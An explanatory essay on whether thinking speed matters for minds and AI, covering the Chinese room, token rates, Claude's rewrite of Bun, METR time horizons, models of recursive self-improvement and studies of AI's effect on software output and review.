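Daniel Dennett thought that a machine needs speed as well as the right program to have a mind. He imagined two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made from beer cans and string. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, since the slow one would not recognize an oncoming car until long after the car had hit it. Dennett was therefore prepared to call only the fast machine "literally a mind".

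As with Sandberg's examples, only relative speed matters. If events in the world unfolded a hundred times more slowly, a creature that thought a hundred times more slowly would be just as intelligent as before. Dennett explicitly rejected the idea that something mysterious emerges above a certain speed. A machine has to keep up with its surroundings, but his argument gives no reason to think that speed beyond that would make it more of a mind.

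Dennett used the argument to suggest, surprisingly, that perhaps only living brains are fast enough. Computers of the time mostly did one thing at a time, while the brain has millions of channels working at once. An electronic machine could copy that arrangement, but each neuron might also use its molecules to process information, and a computer that had to simulate every molecule would fall behind, as computers did with detailed simulations of the weather. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that a neuron couldn't pass on the results of this processing quickly enough to benefit from it. Dennett admitted that the idea was probably hopeless, but still offered to bet a considerable sum that anything with the quick wits of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain in control. The bet looks much worse now than it did in 1987, because computers drive taxis through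 city traffic and hold spoken conversations.

In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), John Searle argued that it makes no difference "how rapid the calculations made by the computer are". He imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer also has only rules for handling symbols by their shape, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. Making it faster wouldn't give it understanding, just as running a simulation of a storm faster wouldn't get anyone wet.

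The room would be extremely slow. A language model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, does about 16 billion operations for each word or piece of a word. At 20 seconds per operation, Searle would need about 10,000 years without a break to produce the first one. Several critics think this slowness is why the story is persuasive. Pinker borrowed a comparison from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make electromagnetic waves, but a hand can wave it only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. Pinker suggested that we similarly fail to recognise understanding when it happens too slowly.

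This is a good reason to distrust our reaction to the room, but it doesn't show that the room understands Chinese. Physicists have a theory that explains why fast waves are visible and slow ones are not, while nobody has a comparable theory of understanding.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin also disagreed with Dennett and saw no reason why an extremely slow system couldn't think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times as fast as we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Searle replied to Dennett in a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, accusing him of assuming that anything that behaves as if it had a mind must have one, an assumption the Chinese room challenges.

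Maudlin and Searle seem right that speed can't decide whether a system understands. If the beer cans don't understand Chinese, it is hard to see how moving them faster would help. But Dennett is right that speed matters to practical intelligence, at least where there is a deadline. Without one, a machine that took a century to prove an important theorem would still have done something clever.

### Running a mind faster

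If a machine could think at all, it might think much faster than we do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this speed superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example was a detailed simulation of a human brain. Running 10,000 times as fast as the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times as fast, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Moravec had imagined something similar in 1978, with surgeons moving a person's mind into a computer that had a control labelled "speed".

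The definition assumes the hardest part, which is that the system can already do everything a human mind can. Running a program faster lets it do more of what it could already do. The chess program that played Levy would play better on a modern computer, but it couldn't discuss the game afterwards.

The program must also have a higher serial speed than a brain, because one thought often depends on the one before. Electronic parts are so much faster than neurons that this is possible even if each thought takes many more sequential steps in the program than in the brain. But if the chain of operations is long enough, the simulation could be slower than the brain even on a computer with far greater throughput.

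The work also has to consist mostly of thinking. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. For a mind that ran a million times as fast as ours, a ten-second wait for someone's reply would feel like nearly four months. It could work on other problems in the meantime, but only those it could make progress on alone.

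### How fast AI systems write

AI systems in 2026 do some intellectual work faster than people, but their advantage is far smaller than it is in arithmetic. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with about four tokens to every three English words. Large models offered to the public typically generate about 100 tokens a second, though the rate varies several-fold with the model and the hardware. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a smaller model for programming, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which it said could generate more than 1,000 tokens a second. Adults type about 50 words a minute and read about 240. The table converts all the rates into English words.

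| Model | Words a minute | Compared with typing | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 90 times as fast | 19 times as fast |
| Fast model, 1,000 tokens a second | 45,000 | 900 times as fast | 190 times as fast |

The lead is only two or three orders of magnitude because each token takes so much arithmetic. A model that uses 100 billion weights for every token does about 200 billion operations per token, or about 20 trillion a second at 100 tokens a second. This happens to be close to Moravec's figure of 40 trillion bits a second for the brain, although a bit isn't the same as an operation.

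Writing is also a serial process, since each token depends on those before it. A model can read a text much faster than it can write one, because the hardware can process many words of an existing text at once. Many models also generate long passages of reasoning before they answer. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, the user waits a minute and forty seconds for the first word of the answer. Developers accept the delay because the answers are usually better.

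### Half a million lines in eleven days

The calendar time of a whole project includes everything else that has to happen. One project from 2026 is unusually well documented. Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 in the programming language Zig, and in 2026 he used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate it into another language, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he did much of the work with a version of Claude that wasn't yet on sale.

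The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main steps. Sumner divided the work among four groups of 16 copies of Claude, which rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each change went through two further reviews for faults before it went in. At the end none of the new code would compile, meaning the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. A press summary on a web forum, *The Rustification of Bun*, gives the total as 11 days and about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. It quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year, which would make the project about 33 times as fast.

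The rewriting took two days, at an average of about 186 lines a minute, or about three lines a minute for each of the 64 copies. A good typist could copy out code at about three lines a minute, though no programmer could translate unfamiliar code that fast for two days without stopping. Much of the project's speed came from the number of copies, and each copy worked at a pace that a person could have followed on a screen.

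The figure of 33 depends on Sumner's own estimate for a job that no team did by hand, like the 100 years in the War Department's press release about ENIAC. The task also suited AI very well. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun already had tests with a million checks that worked whatever language the program was in. This resembles Agar's point that people computerised work that already had established routines. Still, the result seems sound. Eleven days after Sumner published his account, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's own programming tool and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

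Rewriting took up less than a fifth of the 11 days. By Amdahl's law, if Claude had done that part instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days. In a passage Willison quotes, Sumner says he spent most of the time reading the output himself for problems and telling Claude how to change the process.

### One fast system or many copies

Running 64 copies of a model is different from running one copy 64 times as fast. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time. If ten people searched separately at normal speed, the first to find it would do so only somewhat sooner than one person searching alone, depending on how much their times varied.

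If everybody takes exactly ten minutes, the first of ten people also finishes in ten minutes. If the time is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20 minutes, one person takes ten minutes on average, while the first of ten finishes after an average of 20 ÷ 11, or about 1.8 minutes. That is 5.5 times as fast, but only because some of them happen to finish early.

Porting Bun was easier to divide up, because different copies could work on different files. Copies would help much less with a long proof in which every step depends on the one before, just as 200 human computers couldn't speed up the calculation of a single trajectory. Good believed that machines would have an advantage over human committees, since they wouldn't have to communicate through speech, which is slow. With close enough communication, he wrote, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.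 Even then, the machines would have to do steps that depend on one another in order.

### How long a task is

People sometimes mistake another number for a measure of speed. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, publishes a "time horizon" for AI models, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in programming, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The models succeeded less often at tasks that took people longer. METR fitted a curve to the results, which we can write as

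chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs and b says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the model has an even chance of success.

This formula does not include the time the model takes. METR uses human time to measure how difficult a task is, so a model with a horizon of ten hours might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes or in two days. Running the model on chips twice as fast would not change its horizon, unless it had been running out of time.

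The horizon still matters for speed, because working faster helps little if the system makes a mistake that ruins the task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each hour that the task would take a person. With a horizon of ten hours, that risk is about 7 percent an hour. If such a model worked a thousand times as fast as a person, it would take 36 seconds to attempt a ten-hour task and would still fail half the time.

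Someone who can recognise a correct result could let it try again. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would take six minutes and have a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one success. Sumner's million checks made that kind of repetition worthwhile. Without such a test, a person has to read the attempts to find the good one, and might need hours for each.

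## What does computing speed tell us about the effects of advanced AI?

If people need hours to check work that an AI system finished in minutes, a faster system won't save them much time. Many slow steps like this limited the gains from fast calculation, and the American economy grew at much the same long-run rate with computers as it had before them. Whether we should expect the same of AI depends largely on which past cases we compare it with.

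Someone who puts AI in the same reference class, or set of comparable cases, as steam engines, electricity and computers will expect large changes spread over decades. But we can also choose a longer stretch of history. American growth looks steady over the last 150 years, while world growth has jumped at least once in 10,000 years. The economist Robin Hanson estimated in 2008 that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years once industry took over. One or two jumps are very little to base a forecast on, though they show that growth rates can change.

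### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for the first reference class. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they aren't calling AI unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on three stages of technological change. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. Then people adopt the products and slowly change how they work. Faster chips help mainly with the first stage. A laboratory with more computing power can train a better model, but a hospital still has to test a product on patients, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor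 think that in fields where errors are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. They also think high exam scores are a poor guide to AI's economic effects, since passing a bar exam is not much like a lawyer's daily work.

Habit slowed the adoption of OpenAI's more capable reasoning models, but a change to the product overcame much of it within days. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan gave these models as an example of slow adoption. He cited figures from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, showing that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users had used them on a given day, although they had access to them. Altman gave those figures in August 2025 to show how quickly use was rising. A few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically, the shares had reached 7 percent of free users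 and 24 percent of paying users.

Narayanan added that AI systems that improve themselves would also be adopted slowly. His opponents dispute this more than any of his other claims.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that a machine would be designing its successor by 1978. In 1965, he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". This was his name for a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster.

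The disappointing history of computers is compatible with advanced AI having a large effect. Computers sped up calculation but left the rest of the work to people, which limited the effect of computers. If AI can do research, management and programming, it speeds up that work too, which would be a reason to expect a larger effect.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes how this might happen. In September 2027 a fictional company is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they can do as much thinking as 15 million people. The company's algorithms improve 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, and by the end of the year it has AI systems far more capable than any person.

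This is also a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the company that builds the AI also uses it and doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt anything. They could answer that ability is not the same as influence, and that the fictional company still depends on slow institutions to adopt its discoveries. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* compares the two views at length. In November 2025 both groups published a list of points they agree on, including that AI would stop being a normal technology if, in the near future, someone built and deployed a system that could do nearly everything people can do. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether and when such a system will arrive, which computing speed alone can't tell us.

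### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Each year, AI companies have about 2.5 times as much computing for running AI systems, and each unit of computing can run about ten times as many systems of a given ability. The number of such systems they can run therefore grows about 25-fold a year.

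Suppose that AI systems one day contribute as much to research as all human researchers do, and count each contribution as 1, for a total of 2. A year later, the humans contribute 1.04 and the AI systems 25. Total research effort has risen 13-fold, when it would normally have risen by 4 percent. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect this growth to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

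In the simplest economic models of research, the long-run growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of research effort. For technology to advance ten times as fast, effort would have to grow about 48 percent a year instead of 4. That is far less than 25-fold, which helps explain why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in a decade even if AI doesn't speed up its own development and computing power stops growing.

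But the amount of calculation available to scientists has grown at about that rate since 1945, and technology did not advance ten times as fast. Calculation was only one part of research, so the forecast depends on AI replacing human researchers almost completely, including in the work they don't do on a computer. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, and expect it to be quickest in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

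They are less confident that people could cope. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Whole governments would be in a similar position to traders who can't work out why prices are falling until the crash is over.

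### When half the project is experiments

Experiments limit research on AI as well. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 50 go on thinking and programming and 50 on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the first part 50 times as fast, it takes one day. The project now takes 51 days, so it runs about twice as fast:

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 1.96

Thinking a million times as fast would save less than one further day. Amdahl's law applies here too, and it makes the fictional company's 50-fold progress look very optimistic.

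The example assumes that the experiments stay the same. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast has time to analyse old results, run small tests first and drop experiments that are unlikely to be informative. If that cut the waiting from 50 days to 25, the project would take 26 days and run almost four times as fast. Running ten times as fast would require cutting the waiting to nine days. *AI 2027* predicts that AI researchers will choose experiments much better than people do. That may be right, but most of the gain would then come from better judgement rather than speed.

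Experiments use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing for the final training of the models it released, and most of the rest for experiments. Faster chips would shorten these experiments, unless researchers used the extra speed to run larger ones, as weather forecasters did.

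### The feedback condition

A machine that can design a better machine might take longer over each new design than over the one before, because the easy improvements come first. I. J. Good overlooked this when he argued that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight other economists worked out what has to be true for progress to speed up by itself.

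Let A be the efficiency of the methods for training AI. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that the company's researchers and computers stay the same in number, and that

improvement in A per month = c × A^e

where c is a constant and e measures how strongly past progress affects further progress. Two things push e in opposite directions. Better AI helps to find the next improvement, which raises e. But the next improvement is harder to find, which lowers it. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(e − 1). This rises as A rises only if e is greater than 1. In other words, progress accelerates only if each gain in A brings a more than proportionate gain in the pace of improvement. If the gain is exactly proportionate, A keeps growing at a steady rate.

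The table shows how long each doubling of A takes if the first one takes a year.

| Doubling | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |

In the last column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. Economists call that an explosion, although in reality something would stop it first. In the first column, progress slows down even though AI is also improving AI.

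A value of e just above 1 wouldn't look like an explosion for a long time. At 1.05, the second doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the first, and the tenth still takes almost nine months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point using a number from the study of epidemics. An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. Similarly, AI progress feeds itself if each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next generation of systems. This can happen before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast without feeding itself, for instance because companies keep buying more chips.

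Economists have found that e is well below 1 in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, so a steady pace of improvement has required more and more researchers. Studies of software haven't found e above 1 either, at least before counting the help that researchers get from AI. Whether e rises above 1 for AI depends mostly on how much AI helps researchers.

### Nine percent or fifteen

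Cunningham and colleagues made an estimate that they describe as very uncertain. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Doubling training efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assumed that a given percentage increase in total research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage, because both had been roughly tripling every year.

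For the loop to sustain itself, doubling efficiency must double research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that is roughly 15 percent more effective effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's 2026 model, scores one point higher than its predecessor, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than its predecessor did.

To see how much AI helps, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a company survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, which is not enough for the loop to pass the threshold. That would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

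The factor of four is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably much too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported factors of 1.4 to 2, or only 2 to 4 percent per point. But a recent change may not show in an average over 16 points. If the whole factor of four came from the last six points, each of them added 26 percent, well above the threshold. With a factor of two, each would have added 12 percent, just below it.

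The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, that efficiency improves tenfold a year if we count every part of a model's development instead of just the first stage of training. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and even the average of 9 percent would pass it. But if research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, as recent spending suggests, the threshold rises. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems the right reading of their numbers, because the result depends so much on things nobody outside the companies can measure.

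Passing the threshold once would not guarantee a lasting acceleration either. AI may be good at improving one part of the process and useless at another. If software already uses a chip at half its possible speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call it a growth spurt when progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve holds it back.

Some methods also help only in very large training runs, so better ideas would be of little use until the company had enough chips to try them. Data could run short too, since many apparent improvements in methods may have been improvements in the training data.

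An acceleration could also be limited to AI research. A computer can check within minutes whether a new training method lowers the error, so AI systems can practise that kind of work over and over. They can't practise running a clinic or negotiating a treaty in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid progress in programming, mathematics and other easily checked work is more likely in the near term than rapid progress in everything. In that case, both Good and Narayanan could be partly right.

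### Writing code and shipping it

Software is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers took up AI quickly and leave detailed records. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for traces of coding agents, AI systems that can carry out a whole programming task. It estimated that 16 to 23 percent of the projects had used agents within months of their appearance, which is very fast for a new technology. Other occupations may not adopt AI as quickly, because a programmer can try an agent in an afternoon. The estimate also includes projects where someone used an agent only once.

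In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much more software people produce with AI tools. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's records to see when each one first adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

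The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

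The gain from AI shrinks at every step from typing code to publishing a program. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means one can hardly replace the other. If each accounted for half the costs of a stage of production, unlimited free code would raise that stage's output by only 26 percent.

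They also looked at four app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, most of all in Apple's store and Google's store for Chrome. But the total use of new apps in their first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet.

This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But a release can contain one small correction or a year of work, so counting releases could miss increases in their size or quality. The data on finished programs also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be.

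### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens between writing code and releasing it at one medium-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are changes that have been added to the company's programs. The study covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

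The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Output rose by about 12 percent when developers began using the tools, but most of the gain came gradually as they used them more.

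Developers didn't start using AI at random, so some of the estimated effect could come from keen developers who were about to get more done anyway. Other statistical methods gave smaller average effects, one of which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main tool rose twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while output rose 1.7-fold.

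The extra code piled up in front of the reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It responded by letting AI do more of the checking:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Both sides can cite this evidence. People's time for reading code did become the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the company got around much of it within ten months, while the owners of steam-powered factories took decades to rearrange their machines. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which could mean that much of the human review had been unnecessary or that the damage takes longer to appear. He and his colleagues had no data on security failures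 or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

Similar changes are under way in software development. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 usable responses, 78 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, though people with too much to review may have been more likely to respond. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no sign of AI use, and typically a somewhat smaller share of those with signs of it. For developers who direct fleets of agents, the share fell below 30 percent. Their share was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents, so AI explains at most part of the difference.

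### What the AI companies report

Almost all the evidence on AI research itself comes from companies that sell AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company's own work had changed. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before early 2025, and that each person produced eight times as much code. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest caution in using the amount of code to measure progress, since a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with only 30 percent more releases.

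Anthropic later reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company has not reported a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These two statements are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Even on these generous assumptions, the pace couldn't double this way until AI did half of the work. But AI's share rose very quickly in those six months, and if it reached 90 percent, the same formula would allow a tenfold speedup.

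Willison reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $150,000, which suggests that OpenAI finds the agents useful. But the chart measures spending, and at the software firm costs rose far faster than output.

Outside the technology industry, the effects are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 business executives. About nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

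### What to watch for

A slowdown in the supply of chips would be the most informative test. Each year, companies have trained their models with four to five times as much computing power as the year before, so it is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to its own progress. If that growth stalled and models kept improving at least as fast, the feedback Good described would be the likely reason. If they improved more slowly, their earlier progress probably depended on the additional chips.

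Companies could also measure the feedback directly instead of asking engineers how much AI helps. They could give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare what the teams discover. Repeated gains above 15 percent per point on Epoch's index would be strong evidence for an acceleration, while gains of 2 or 3 percent would be strong evidence against one in the near future. Without such trials, a rise in the share of work that AI leads would be hard to interpret.

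The gap between code and releases matters more for testing Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It should stay wide if people remain the bottleneck. If releases and use start to catch up with the amount of code, AI is taking over the later stages too. The same comparison would be a stronger test in medicine, where we could count the drugs that reach patients rather than the molecules that AI proposes. An increase in approved drugs within a few years would be hard to reconcile with a lag of decades.

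Economic growth is a slower test. American output per hour has grown by about 3 percent a year in its best long periods since 1947, so growth of 5 percent a year for a decade would set AI apart from earlier technologies. Another decade at 2 percent would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but a year or two at that rate would be weak evidence, since computers also took years to affect measured productivity.

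The forecasts also cover different periods. *AI 2027* will have been wrong about its dates if 2028 begins without AI systems that can do nearly all AI research by themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote of a serious chance within about ten years, so much less of their forecast could be shown wrong by then. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly risk revising their forecast to fit events if they treat each job that AI takes over quickly as one where adoption was always going to be easy. They could avoid this by naming now which jobs they expect to change slowly, and how slowly.
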